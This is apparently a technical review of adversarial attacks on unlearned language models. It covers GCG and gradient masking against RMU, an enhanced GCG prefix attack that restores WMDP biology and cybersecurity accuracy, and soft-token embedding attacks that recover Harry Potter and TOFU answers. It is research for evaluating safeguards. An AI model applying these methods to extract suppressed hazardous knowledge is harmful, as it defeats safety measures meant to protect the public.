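Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers say a defense relies on gradient masking if it spoils the attacker's gradients without removing the inputs that fool the model. Suppose a classifier chooses between "cat" and "dog" by whether a score is positive or negative, and turns the score into a probability. Multiplying the score by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, so every image that fooled it before still does. But for most images, the probability of the right answer is now so close to 1 that the gradient of its logarithm rounds to zero on a computer. An attacker who follows gradients then has no direction to follow and may report that the classifier is robust.

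An RMU model could resist GCG for a similar reason. The flat region in Dang and colleagues' derivation covers hazardous text, while the second term of the RMU loss keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values, so the activations must start to vary again somewhere between the two. An input that made the model process a hazardous question as it processes harmless text would lie outside the flat region. A gradient computed inside that region can't show whether such an input exists. Łucki and colleagues later changed the loss to match the original model's activations and found inputs that raise WMDP accuracy. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) also uses this attack.

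A failed search therefore shows only that one optimizer, with a particular loss, starting point and budget, did not find a working input. This is evidence of removal only if the same search would usually succeed on a model that had kept the knowledge. A careful evaluator would check for masking by running a gradient-free search, or by testing suffixes optimized on the original model, as Yuan and colleagues did with NPO.

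Li and colleagues' other evidence is mixed. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off a model's activations, on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer of the CUT models, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. Masking can't explain this result because it doesn't depend on a token search, although a probe can find only what the distorted activations still contain. However, further training restored the WMDP cybersecurity accuracy of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model after CUT. According to the paper's text, this training used the cybersecurity retain set, which consists of general computing material, but according to a figure caption, it used the forget set. If it used the retain set, much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, whereas training on the forget set may have taught it again.

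Masking also complicates a measurement by Feng and colleagues on Zephyr-7B and WMDP-related text. They used the same kind of ratio as Ghosal and colleagues, dividing the length of a text by the length of the shortest string that produces it. After RMU, the ratio was lower than in the original model for biology and cybersecurity, and about the same for chemistry, which RMU had not targeted. They conclude that hazardous knowledge had become harder to extract. It was harder to extract with their search, but poor gradients alone could produce the same pattern. A search with poor gradients finds only longer strings, and RMU would worsen the gradients only for the subjects whose activations it distorts.

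### Smaller searches since then

A later failure involved a model that had certainly kept the knowledge. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) worked with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. When features typical of hazardous biology become active, their method sets another feature to a fixed value while the model runs. This lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology test from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to guessing.

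Khoriaty and colleagues then attacked the clamped model, an RMU version and the original on a single question, with a search much like GCG. The search used a 32-token suffix and 200 iterations of 32 candidates each. That made 6,400 candidates in all, a fortieth of the number in Zou and colleagues' main experiments. The original model wrote text on the topic, and the other two wrote gibberish. But clamping doesn't change the weights, so the search failed on a model from which nothing had been removed. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can easily switch clamping off. They also concede that the attack was probably too weak. Others had already broken established unlearning methods with enough computing power, so a search that could not break RMU either was a poor test of clamping.

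The GCG results in Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, are harder to interpret. The paper asks whether patterns in a model's activations can predict how easily attacks will recover unlearned knowledge, and GCG is one of four attacks in it. Peleg and colleagues took three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and unlearned three subjects: Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. For each model and subject they attacked only the five questions with the shortest answers, with a 20-token suffix and 500 steps. An attack counted as a success if the reply contained a keyword from the answer or had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.25. Converting their success rates into numbers of questions gives these totals:

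| Model after | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0 of 45 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 of 45 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers (DPO) | 24 of 45 |
| NPO | 38 of 45 |
| NPO with a penalty for changes on the retain set | 30 of 45 |
| RMU | 39 of 40 |
| Replacing answers, as in *Who's Harry Potter?* | 0 of 45 |

A figure caption in the paper states that Llama 3 resisted GCG under every method, but the full results show that every attack on a Llama 3 model unlearned with NPO or RMU succeeded.

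RMU seems to have changed the models very little in these runs, so GCG's 39 successes out of 40 on RMU models don't overturn the Yi-34B result. The ROUGE-L score on the forget set moved by no more than 0.01 in any run, and in several it rose. Attacks on RMU models that still behave much like the originals can't show whether GCG works against successful RMU. It is also hard to see how GCG could fail on all 45 questions to the original models, as the first row of the table reports, and then succeed on nearly all of them after such a slight change. A fault in the runs on the original models seems more likely than a real difference in what the models know.

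Even if the runs were sound, the successes would not prove recovery. The search targeted the first eight tokens of the correct answer, which may be the whole answer for the shortest ones, so it could have forced the model to output the keyword that the scoring looked for. The gradient ascent result is the closest to the earlier failures. All nine gradient ascent models scored 0.000 on the forget set before the attack, and GCG succeeded on one question. Without a working run on the original models, the results cannot show whether gradient ascent removed the answers or 500 steps were too few to reach them.

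## Enhanced GCG: prefixes that raise WMDP accuracy

GCG's failures could have meant that no effective prefix existed or that the search was poorly directed. Łucki and colleagues studied how RMU distorts a model's activations and adapted the search to it. Their attack, enhanced GCG, found a string of tokens that, when placed before each question, raised an RMU model's accuracy on the WMDP biology test from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Others who have since run the attack on RMU models recovered much less accuracy, and the 53.9% figure depends on how the evaluator reads the model's answer.

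### Fitting the search to RMU

Łucki and colleagues looked for where the distortion begins by comparing the activations of the tokens in a hazardous question with one another. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At the seventh layer of the RMU model, the last layer changed by unlearning, the tokens before the first hazardous term had only moderately similar activations. From the first token of that term onwards, nearly all activations pointed in almost the same direction, with similarities above 0.8. The original model showed no such pattern.

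Enhanced GCG therefore optimizes a prefix instead of a suffix, to keep the model from recognizing the topic. Much of the rest of its design comes from FLRT, Thompson and Sklar's attack on safety-trained chatbots. FLRT lets the adversarial string grow and shrink during the search, and it stops optimizing for target tokens that the model already predicts well. It also uses a second copy of the chatbot, fine-tuned to be malicious, and rewards strings that bring the attacked model's activations close to the copy's. Łucki and colleagues used the original Zephyr-7B as this second model. They dropped FLRT's penalty for unnatural text, since the prefix doesn't need to read naturally. They also set a minimum length of 100 tokens, five times the length of the usual GCG suffix, because Thompson and Sklar had found long strings more effective.

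Finally, enhanced GCG starts the search on a harder prompt from a prefix already optimized on an easier one. This may help particularly with RMU, whose flat region gives a search little guidance, because a prefix that already works on one question may start the next search outside that region.

### The loss

Let $a$ be the prefix, $x$ the question and $t$ the first ten tokens of the original model's response. Let $m_1,\dots,m_n$ be the next 25 tokens of that response, and $L$ the set of layers to match. The main term of the loss is

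$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}=\frac{1}{n|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert M^{(l)}_{\text{unl}}(m_i\mid a,x,t,m_{<i})-M^{(l)}_{\text{orig}}(m_i\mid a,x,t,m_{<i})\right\rVert_2^2,$$

where $M^{(l)}(m_i\mid\cdot)$ is a model's activation at token $m_i$ in layer $l$, given the text before it. The search minimizes this together with the usual loss on the ten target tokens.

In FLRT, the second model does not receive the prefix, so its activations are a fixed target. Łucki and colleagues give the prefix to both models, so the target changes with the prefix. Suppose that some token's activation is a single number, equal to 2 in the original model without a prefix. A prefix changes it to 3 in the original model and to 3.5 in the unlearned one. Against the fixed target, the loss is $1.5^2=2.25$, mostly because 100 extra tokens would shift the activations of any model. Against the moving target,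 the loss is $0.5^2=0.25$, which measures what is left of the unlearning.

The drawback is that a prefix can make the two models' activations match even if neither model can then answer the question. Changing both numbers to 7, for example, would give a loss of zero. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that activations may drift like this, but they found the moving target much more effective in practice. The loss on the ten target tokens also works against such drift.

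For RMU they made further changes. Because the distortion can begin within the question, the sum also covers the tokens of $x$ and $t$. Earlier tokens count for more, since an error there carries over to everything that follows. The layers are 5, 6 and 7, the three that RMU training updates, with multipliers $\mu_l$ that make each layer's share of the loss about equally large. If $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are all the tokens after the prefix, the term becomes roughly

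$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}^{\text{RMU}}=\frac{1}{3N}\sum_{l=5}^{7}\mu_l\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\left\lVert M^{(l)}_{\text{unl}}(s_i\mid a,s_{<i})-M^{(l)}_{\text{orig}}(s_i\mid a,s_{<i})\right\rVert_2^2,$$

with weights $w_i$ that fall steadily from 2 to 1.

These layers are a good choice because the unlearned model and the original have identical weights from the eighth layer on. If their activations after the seventh layer matched at every token, including those of the prefix, both models would give the same answer. A perfect match would therefore give the unlearned model the same accuracy as the original model with the prefix in place. This is not guaranteed for NPO, because its training can change every layer.

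RMU training keeps activations on harmless text near their original values. A prefix that makes the first few layers of an RMU model represent a hazardous question as harmless should therefore produce activations that nearly match the original model's.

### Results on Zephyr-7B

Łucki and colleagues attacked the RMU model published by Li and colleagues, an NPO model of their own, and a third model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to refuse hazardous questions. The DPO model serves as a baseline because refusal training is not expected to erase knowledge. The arrows in the table show the change from accuracy without an attack to accuracy with a prefix. The chat format adds the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

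| WMDP test | Original model | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, plain text | 64.4% | 29.9 → 53.9% | 29.5 → 46.0% | 27.9 → 49.0% |
| Biology, chat format | 63.5% | 31.7 → 51.4% | 32.5 → 49.4% | 30.0 → 47.8% |
| Cybersecurity, plain text | 42.6% | 27.7 → 35.3% | 32.7 → 37.0% | 33.5 → 36.7% |
| Cybersecurity, chat format | 41.8% | 28.9 → 33.0% | 31.1 → 36.0% | 34.6 → 36.7% |

On the biology test in plain text, the prefix for RMU recovered 70% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed, or about 305 more correct answers. The prefixes for NPO and DPO recovered 47% and 58%. By this measure, knowledge was easier to recover after RMU than after DPO, the ordinary refusal training. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning shares the weaknesses of safety training, although they see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO. The comparison with NPO is not quite fair, because their NPO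 model had also lost six points on the general MMLU test, while the RMU model had lost only one. General damage may explain some of the accuracy that the prefix failed to recover in the NPO model.

The cybersecurity gains are much smaller. With 1,987 questions, the difference between two scores would vary by about 1.5 points by chance, so the DPO model's 3.2-point gain is not far above noise. RMU's 7.6-point gain is clearly real, and it closes about half of a gap that was only 15 points wide.

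Another input attack in the same paper suggests that the prefix did not recover all the knowledge the RMU model retained. Łucki and colleagues inserted spaces and symbols into the words of a question wherever the seventh-layer activations pointed in the direction that RMU had introduced, and repeated this until few or none did. At the best setting, the RMU model scored only 2.2 points below the original model on the same altered questions. Inserting characters at regular intervals made no significant difference, so the position of the changes mattered. The procedure uses the original model to find the direction, but it has no target answer and only keeps RMU's distortion of the activations from starting.

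One prefix works on many questions, but it may fail when the format changes. Some prefixes worked only in the chat format and others only in plain text. The largest difference was 20 points, for a prefix that reached 51.4% in the chat format and 31.2% in plain text. The table also gives 51.4% as the chat-format result, so the two biology results for RMU probably come from different prefixes. Unlearning and refusal training can be just as sensitive to format. An early DPO model, trained only in the chat format, scored 28.7% on the biology test in that format and 46.8% in plain text, without any attack. Łucki and colleagues therefore trained their final models on both formats. An evaluator who tests only one format can miss a successful attack or unlearning that doesn't cover the other format.

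### Smaller gains in later tests

The authors of *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* ran the published code for enhanced GCG on ten unlearned models for each subject. Besides RMU and NPO, they included three newer methods. SimNPO is a version of NPO that no longer compares the model with the original. OrthoGrad removes from each unlearning step the part that would interfere with the retain set. Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model to avoid words that mark expertise in a topic. The results on WMDP biology were:

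| Method | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B on MMLU, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9% | 69.1% | 60.1% |
| RMU | 31.7 → 36.4% | 25.0 → 28.1% | 40.2% |
| ELM | 26.6 → 49.3% | 33.2 → 49.1% | 53.9% |
| NPO | 25.3 → 51.7% | 29.5 → 54.2% | 49.0% |
| SimNPO | 45.6 → 41.4% | 26.1 → 60.1% | 37.1% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 → 47.4% | 27.4 → 62.5% | 53.8% |

On Llama-3-8B, Enhanced GCG recovered more than three quarters of the accuracy lost to unlearning with simNPO and with OrthoGrad. Two attacks that use only ordinary dialogue, without gradients, recovered almost nothing from the same two models. On the Zephyr model unlearned with simNPO, however, the Enhanced GCG prefix lowered accuracy by four points.

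The attack raised accuracy on Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU by under 5 points, which is surprising because Łucki and colleagues gained 24 points on the same public checkpoint. The cybersecurity score barely changed, from 30.4% to 31.0%.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) also reports only a small gain against RMU. The team, several of whom had earlier worked on the mathematical explanation of GCG's failure, trained their own RMU version of Zephyr-7B and ran enhanced GCG for 1,500 steps. With cybersecurity data, the attack raised the cybersecurity score from 28.6% to 30.4%, a gain of 1.8 points, compared with 7.6 points for Łucki and colleagues. Dang and colleagues describe the attack as making a target continuation more likely and do not mention matching activations, so they may have run a weaker version.

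They also tested the prefixes optimized with cybersecurity data on biology questions. Their RMU model's biology score stayed at about 28%, but the score rose from 29.4% to 41.3% for a variant that adapts the size of the random vector to the original activations. It also rose from 33.3% to 49.4% for a DPO model trained with random noise added to the retain-set activations. A prefix optimized with cybersecurity data is unlikely to contain answers about biology. It more probably disabled something that the two subjects shared, or made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general.

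### What could explain the gap

The two results come from the same public RMU checkpoint, so they can't both measure what the model still knows. Some attack could recover most or all of its biology knowledge. Łucki and colleagues also restored over 60% accuracy by light fine-tuning and by removing a direction from the activations. The 36.4% reported in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* therefore reflects the limits of the attack more than the model's remaining knowledge.

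One possible cause is the penalty for unnatural text. Łucki and colleagues dropped it, while the settings in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* include a fluency multiplier of 1.5 and a repetition multiplier of 3. If these were active, the search would have rejected some strings that matched the activations better but looked less like language. But the penalty presumably applied to the other unlearning methods too, and the same attack doubled the NPO model's score. The penalty can therefore be the main cause only if RMU needs less natural prefixes than NPO does.

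A cause specific to RMU would fit the pattern better. Łucki and colleagues changed the loss for RMU, giving early tokens more weight and matching activations within the question. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* lists layers 5 to 7 but mentions neither change. An attack without them would be optimized to correct activations in the response, after the question had already triggered the distortion.

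Luck and selection may also matter. Łucki and colleagues had at least 24 prefixes of varying strength for the RMU model, and reporting the best of many searches will give a higher figure than running the search once. Choosing the best prefix by its test score inflates the result only slightly, since chance accounts for little more than a point in any one score on 1,273 questions. Many searches help mainly by giving more opportunities to find a prefix that really works. The later authors ran the attack in two stages to make it less dependent on its starting point, but this may not have been enough.

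The formats may also have been mismatched. A prefix optimized for one format and scored in the other could appear to fail almost completely, as the one that dropped from 51.4% to 31.2% did. The simplest check would be to score Łucki and colleagues' successful prefix with the later paper's evaluation code. If accuracy stayed at about 54%, the difference would come from the search, and if it fell to about 36%, the difference would come from the scoring.

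### A low score from a damaged model

On Llama-3-8B, the RMU model scored only 28.1% under attack, the lowest figure in the table. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* takes this as a sign of robust erasure. But RMU also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU from 60.1% to 40.2%, and on the biology subjects within MMLU from 74.7% to 37.9%. The paper also tested the models on 100 harmless questions, written by GPT-5.2, on topics close to the hazardous ones. The original Llama model answered all of them correctly, while the RMU model answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give. A model that can no longer answer ordinary biology questions will do badly on hazardous ones whether or not RMU has erased the hazardous knowledge.

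Still, damage of this size is not enough to protect a model from the attack. SimNPO left Llama-3-8B with an even lower MMLU score, 37.1%, and only 29% on the harmless neighboring questions, yet a prefix raised its WMDP biology accuracy to 60.1%. The knowledge behind those answers had apparently survived whatever lowered the other scores. SimNPO may have taught the model to avoid the right letter in all kinds of multiple-choice questions, which a single prefix could undo, whereas RMU may have damaged activations that the model needs for any answer about biology.

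Running MMLU and the harmless questions with the prefix in place would help tell these apart. If the simNPO model's scores rose along with its WMDP accuracy, the prefix would be reversing a general suppression. If the RMU model's scores stayed low, that would be evidence of lasting damage, though a poor prefix could produce the same result. Neither Łucki and colleagues nor *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reports such a test.

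The RMU version of Llama-3-8B for cybersecurity is an even clearer case. Its MMLU score is 23.0%, slightly below guessing. It scored 26.57% on the cybersecurity questions both without an attack and under each of the two dialogue attacks. The simNPO model also scored 26.57% under both dialogue attacks. The two models were probably choosing the same letter for every question, since their scores would otherwise be unlikely to match to the second decimal. The RMU model scored 26.47% with enhanced GCG, but this is not evidence for or against erasure, because the model had stopped answering multiple-choice questions at all.

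The training settings may explain the damage. The biology model was trained with RMU's $\alpha$ set to 5 and a random target vector of size 30, while Dang and colleagues used 1,200 and 6.5 for their RMU models. If $\alpha$ is the weight on keeping harmless activations unchanged in both papers, training protected the Llama model far less and pushed it much harder away from its original activations. A fairer test of RMU on Llama-3-8B would need a version that keeps most of its MMLU accuracy.

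### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

All the scores so far take the most probable letter as the model's answer. Feng and colleagues also scored the text of the model's open-ended output. For enhanced GCG on the biology test, they report 53.9% with letters and 26.3% with open-ended output. The 53.9% matches the figure from Łucki and colleagues, so Feng and colleagues probably rescored the same prefix instead of running a new search.

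Their paper defines two ways to score a multiple-choice question. Let $q$ be the question alone, $p$ the question together with its four options, and $a_1,\dots,a_4$ the texts of the options. The model's choice is then

$$\hat{\ell}=\underset{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}{\arg\max}\ \pi_\theta(\ell\mid p)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat{a}=\underset{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_4\}}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|a|}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q).$$

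The first formula picks a letter. The second picks the option whose text has the highest average log-probability per token when the model isn't shown the list of options.

It isn't clear whether the 26.3% comes from the second formula or from text the model wrote freely. The paper's main text describes open-ended generation, but the caption of the results figure refers to maximum text. With four options, 26.3% is no better than guessing, so the score would not show that the prefix recovered anything. If the model wrote freely, guessing would score close to zero, and 26.3% would mean about 335 correct answers.

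The 64.4% figure is also the wrong comparison for either version, because it is a letter score. Some questions make little sense without their options, such as "Which of these animals is not a mammal?" The original model would therefore probably score lower with text than with letters, so its own text score is needed to show how much of the drop to 26.3% is due to unlearning.

An RMU model could plausibly recover its answer letters before its sentences because a letter is a single token, produced immediately after the question. A written answer on a hazardous topic is likely to contain hazardous terms, and each of these may set off the distortion again. Łucki and colleagues saw something similar without any attack when they asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria. It began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", and soon produced nonsense. They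 suspect a feedback loop, in which each slightly hazardous word adds distortion to the words after it. Enhanced GCG matches activations over only the first 35 tokens of a response, so it does not directly optimize against a later breakdown.

Łucki and colleagues trained their NPO model on multiple-choice questions to make the correct letter and its text less likely as an answer. A prefix might therefore restore the model's choice of the correct letter by undoing a change specific to the multiple-choice format.

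Feng and colleagues also found that the answer format can change which unlearning method looks better. They searched for a separate short suffix for each of the first 100 questions in every WMDP subject, and counted a success if a short enough suffix made the model give the correct answer. When the correct letter only had to be more probable than the other three, the unlearned models were almost as easy to attack as the original. When it had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, both RMU and NPO made attacks much harder. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU still made attacks harder on the subjects it had targeted, but attacks on NPO models succeeded more often than attacks on the original.

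Feng and colleagues conclude that a high letter score does not prove that the information is in the model, since the prefix may only improve multiple-choice accuracy. They also argue that 100 tokens are enough to contain the answers. But a model with no information about a question could do better than guessing only if the prefix supplied the answer or the wording of the options gave it away. Unless the prefix supplied the answers or the options contain many such clues, the rise from 29.9% to 53.9% means that the model can still tell many right answers from wrong ones.

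Higher WMDP accuracy still matters to an auditor checking whether any knowledge remains in the weights, even if the model's written answers score poorly. Someone seeking dangerous knowledge usually does not have a list of four options that includes the right answer, so the written answers matter more to them. The evidence that enhanced GCG restores those answers in an RMU model is weak.

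## Optimizing input embeddings: results on Harry Potter and TOFU

An attacker who can feed vectors directly into a model doesn't have to choose among tokens, so ordinary gradient descent can replace GCG's trial and error. Schwinn and colleagues used such an attack on the Llama 2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. Without the attack, the model answered 2 of 55 questions about the books. With one optimized vector after each question, it answered up to 17, although neither the questions nor the attack's targets contained the answers. On TOFU, the same attack nearly doubled the word overlap between the model's replies and the reference answers, but that result is much harder to interpret.

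### One step of the attack

The soft tokens come after the question and start as the embeddings of exclamation marks. After them comes the target, an opening phrase such as "Indeed, the village is named". The attacker runs the model on the whole text, computes the loss on the target, and takes the gradient with respect to the soft tokens. The weights and the question's own embeddings stay fixed. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the target and $e_t$ the soft tokens after $t$ steps, the update is

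$$e_{t+1}=e_t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_{e_t}\mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(x\oplus e_t),\,y\big)\Big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so each step moves every number in every soft token by exactly $\alpha$, up or down, whichever should lower the loss. Schwinn and colleagues use $\alpha=0.001$ and 100 steps.

For example, the toy loss from the token search, $(z_1-1)^2+9(z_2-1)^2$, is 10 at $(0,0)$, and its gradient there is $(-2,-18)$. Both entries are negative, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the first step raises both $z_1$ and $z_2$ by 0.1, which lowers the loss to 8.1. Nine more steps lead to $(1,1)$, where the loss is zero.

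On the first step, plain gradient descent would move the second number nine times as far as the first. With $\alpha=0.12$ it would overshoot the minimum by more each time and diverge, while the signed version would end up hovering within 0.08 of it. Schwinn and colleagues tried several other optimizers, including gradient descent with momentum, and found signed steps the most stable. But signed steps don't shrink as the loss approaches zero, so a soft token that already produces the target keeps moving as fast as before.

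This attack changes all the soft tokens at each step, whereas GCG replaces one token. It sets no explicit limit on how far the soft tokens may move, because the changes don't need to be too small for a person to notice, as they often do in attacks on image classifiers. In practice, 100 steps of 0.001 can't change any number in the embeddings by more than 0.1.

A person can't type soft tokens into a chat window. In experiments on safety-trained chatbots, Schwinn and colleagues found that rounding them to the nearest real tokens did not give an effective text attack. The starting point of the optimization may matter a little. An early version of the paper reports that it made no considerable difference to the results, but the NeurIPS version adds that starting from one repeated character often made the model repeat that character.

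### Reading answers from the middle of the model

Schwinn and colleagues also looked for answers that the model might compute and then suppress before writing its reply. The Llama 2 model has 32 layers, and normally only the last one's activations become logits. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. This gives the token that the model would write if the remaining layers did nothing. Let $h_k^{(l)}$ be the activation in layer $l$ after the model has written $k$ tokens, and $U$ the conversion to logits. Each layer then proposes a token,

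$$w_{k+1}^{(l)}=\underset{v}{\arg\max}\,\big[U(h_k^{(l)})\big]_v,\qquad l=1,\dots,32,$$

but only the last layer's proposal, $w_{k+1}^{(32)}$, joins the text that the model reads at the next step. At the end there are 32 sequences of tokens, and a correct answer in any of them counts.

This procedure suits the Harry Potter model because Eldan and Russinovich trained the model only on what it should output. As a result, its earlier layers could still retrieve a name that later layers replace with something generic.

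However, the procedure is poor at finding names of several tokens. Suppose "Hogsmeade" is split into "Hogs" and "meade", and layer 25 produces "Hogs" but the last layer adds "Oak" to the text. The next token must then follow "Oak", so layer 25 is unlikely to produce "meade". The extra layers can therefore add mainly one-token answers and names that the last layer almost completed. In the experiments, the last layer gave the most correct answers and the first 16 layers gave none.

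### Fifty-five questions about Harry Potter

The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, or 19 of 55. The unlearned model answered 3.6%, or 2. Converted from percentages in the same way, the results under attack were:

| Correct answers out of 55 | 1 soft token | 5 soft tokens | 20 soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual attack, last layer | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Individual attack, all layers | 14 | 12 | 11 |
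| Universal attack, last layer | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Universal attack, all layers | 17 | 17 | 14 |

The best universal attacks reached 30.9%, two questions short of the original model. Without the earlier layers, the best result was 14 questions. The earlier layers added five questions in one of the six comparisons and three in each of the others, so most of what the attack recovered was in the text the model wrote.

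The attack's 30.9% is not directly comparable to the original model's accuracy, though Schwinn and colleagues describe the two as close. The original model was scored on single replies, while an attacked question counted as solved if the answer appeared at any of the scored steps. The conference version gives both 20 and 100 as the number of these steps. Repeated sampling from the unlearned model, without soft tokens, already reached 27.8%.

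The original model's score is also surprisingly low. The questions ask for things like Hermione's last name and the sport Harry plays, and Eldan and Russinovich say Llama 2 knows the books very thoroughly. The model probably lost points because of the prompt format or the keyword search, not because it didn't know the answers. Attacking the original model in the same way would have given a fairer upper limit. Without that run, 17 out of 19 doesn't mean the attack recovered nine tenths of the knowledge.

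The unlearned model's score of 2 may also depend on the format. Chen and colleagues found that the same model revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when they paraphrased their prompts by hand and used a chat template. They suspect that training overfitted the model to a format in which a blank line separates the prompt from the reply. Four of the eight unattacked replies that Schwinn and colleagues print do begin with a blank line. If Chen and colleagues are right, almost anything placed between the question and the reply might weaken the unlearning. A run with the opening phrase and unoptimized exclamation marks would show how much the optimization adds, but Schwinn and colleagues don't report one.

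The conference version keeps the results for all layers, drops the rows for the last layer alone, and adds two attacks by Patil, Hase and Bansal on the model's internal predictions. One uses the logit lens to collect likely tokens from intermediate layers, and the other looks for tokens whose probability changes most from one layer to the next. They scored 7.2% and 9.0% (4 and 5 questions). Reading the intermediate layers is therefore not enough to explain the 17 answers. But if these two attacks used the questions without the opening phrase, that phrase, rather than the soft tokens, could explain part of the difference.

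### Where the names could have come from

Without an attack, the unlearned model answered a question about Harry's godfather by describing a boy in *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel. It gave "Sprinkles" as the name of Hagrid's giant spider, and answered that Hermione has no last name because she does not appear in *The Hunger Games*. Under attack, it correctly answered Sirius Black, Aragog and Granger, although emoji interrupted some of the replies.

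As with "Hogsmeade", neither the questions nor the targets contained these names, so the model's weights are their only plausible source. A model that had lost the name "Aragog" would be very unlikely to produce it by chance, even in a hundred attempts.

Even without a never-trained model for comparison, this is good evidence that the unlearned model still connected some of these characters with their names. The evidence is weaker for answers that are easier to guess, and the paper includes too few replies to show how many of the 17 were as distinctive as Aragog.

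The result is weaker evidence that the model remembers the novels themselves. Eldan and Russinovich had already found a few leaks in their model and judged them all to be at the level of a Wikipedia article. They suspected that these came from material outside the books, such as text about merchandise or the theme park, which their unlearning did not cover. Names like Sirius Black and Aragog could have survived in the same way. The attack therefore contradicts the claim that the model has forgotten Harry Potter, but not the narrower claim that it has lost whatever only a reader of the books would know.

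### Overfitting to the opening phrase

In every row of the table, the attack did worse with 20 soft tokens than with one. More soft tokens did help when Schwinn and colleagues attacked the safety-trained Llama 2 chatbot. Individual attacks succeeded on 89.4% of harmful requests with one soft token and on 100% with 20.

The two experiments used different criteria for success. The chatbot attack counted as successful if the reply contained no typical refusal phrase, so getting the model to begin with an opening such as "Sure, here is" was nearly enough. For a Harry Potter question, the model must also give the right name, which the loss doesn't measure.

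Schwinn and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. In Llama 2, one soft token consists of 4,096 numbers, so 20 consist of 81,920. More numbers allow more ways to make the opening phrase likely. Some of these will spoil the rest of the answer, because the soft tokens are still part of the model's input when it generates the name. For example, one set of soft tokens might make the text look like the start of a confident quiz answer, while another might only raise the probability of "Indeed" and the rest of the opening phrase. Both could reach the same loss, but only the first would help the model produce "Hogsmeade".

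Universal attacks may do better than individual ones for the same reason. A single input that must work with 55 different opening phrases can't rely on the peculiarities of any one of them.

The signed steps may add to the problem because they stay at full size even after the opening phrase has become likely. At each step, 20 soft tokens together move about 4.5 times as far as a single token in Euclidean distance.

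In the conference version, Schwinn and colleagues examine how far the soft tokens moved. Larger movements were associated with lower success rates and higher perplexity, meaning less fluent text. The plotted perplexities are below 1, which is impossible, so they are probably average losses, which would also be higher for less fluent text. The plot is consistent with the overfitting explanation but doesn't prove it, because soft tokens also tend to move further as optimization continues. A more direct test would stop each run as soon as the opening phrase became likely, then check whether 20 soft tokens still did worse than one.

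The drop is steeper on questions that the attack was not optimized on. Schwinn and colleagues split the 55 questions in two ways, and the percentages they report correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Training questions | Test questions | Layers | 1 soft token | 5 soft tokens | 20 soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 28 | All | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 27 | 28 | Last | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 13 | 42 | All | 12 | 7 | 7 |
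| 13 | 42 | Last | 10 | 4 | 3 |

The best attack got the model to answer 12 of 42 questions (28.6%) whose opening phrases the search had never used. Without an attack, the model answered only two questions in the whole set, so at least ten of these twelve answers were new. With 20 soft tokens and only the last layer, the model answered just 3 of the same 42, hardly more than with no attack. A soft prompt that works on its training questions may therefore be of little use on others.

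Training on 13 questions gave better test results (12 of 42, or 28.6%) than training on 27 (5 of 28). Schwinn and colleagues saw a similar pattern with harmful requests and suggest that less training data meant fewer optimization steps. This would be another case of overfitting, but chance could easily produce a difference this large. The test questions also differed between the splits, and 28.6% is the highest of twelve results, which inflates it somewhat.

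### Continuing sentences from the first novel

The conference version adds an experiment on Llama 3 8B, which had not undergone unlearning. Schwinn and colleagues took pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book and optimized one soft prompt on 527 of them, with the second sentence of each pair as the target. On 100 other pairs, the soft prompt raised the ROUGE-1 score of the model's continuations from 0.11 to 0.22. They conclude that embedding attacks can extract training data, though they call the results preliminary.

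The evidence is much weaker than for the 55 questions because this time the targets came from the book. The optimization could adapt the soft prompt to the names, dialogue and usual sentence length in 527 passages, which would increase the overlap with other passages. A score of 0.22 also leaves most of the words unmatched, so it doesn't show that the model reproduced any sentence. Repeating the experiment with a novel published after Llama 3's training would show how much of the gain comes from imitating an author's style.

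### The ROUGE scores on TOFU

TOFU raises the same problem of style. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on all of its invented authors and then unlearned 1% of the data, which covers two authors and 40 questions. They used gradient ascent for one model and gradient difference for another, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

Attacks with soft tokens raised the two models' ROUGE-1 scores from 0.28 and 0.26 to between 0.49 and 0.54. Universal attacks did about as well as individual ones, and the number of soft tokens made little difference. On held-out questions the scores were between 0.46 and 0.52, although the appendix text gives a maximum of 0.41. The held-out split is a weaker test than the one on Harry Potter, because every question has the same target, "Sure, the answer is".

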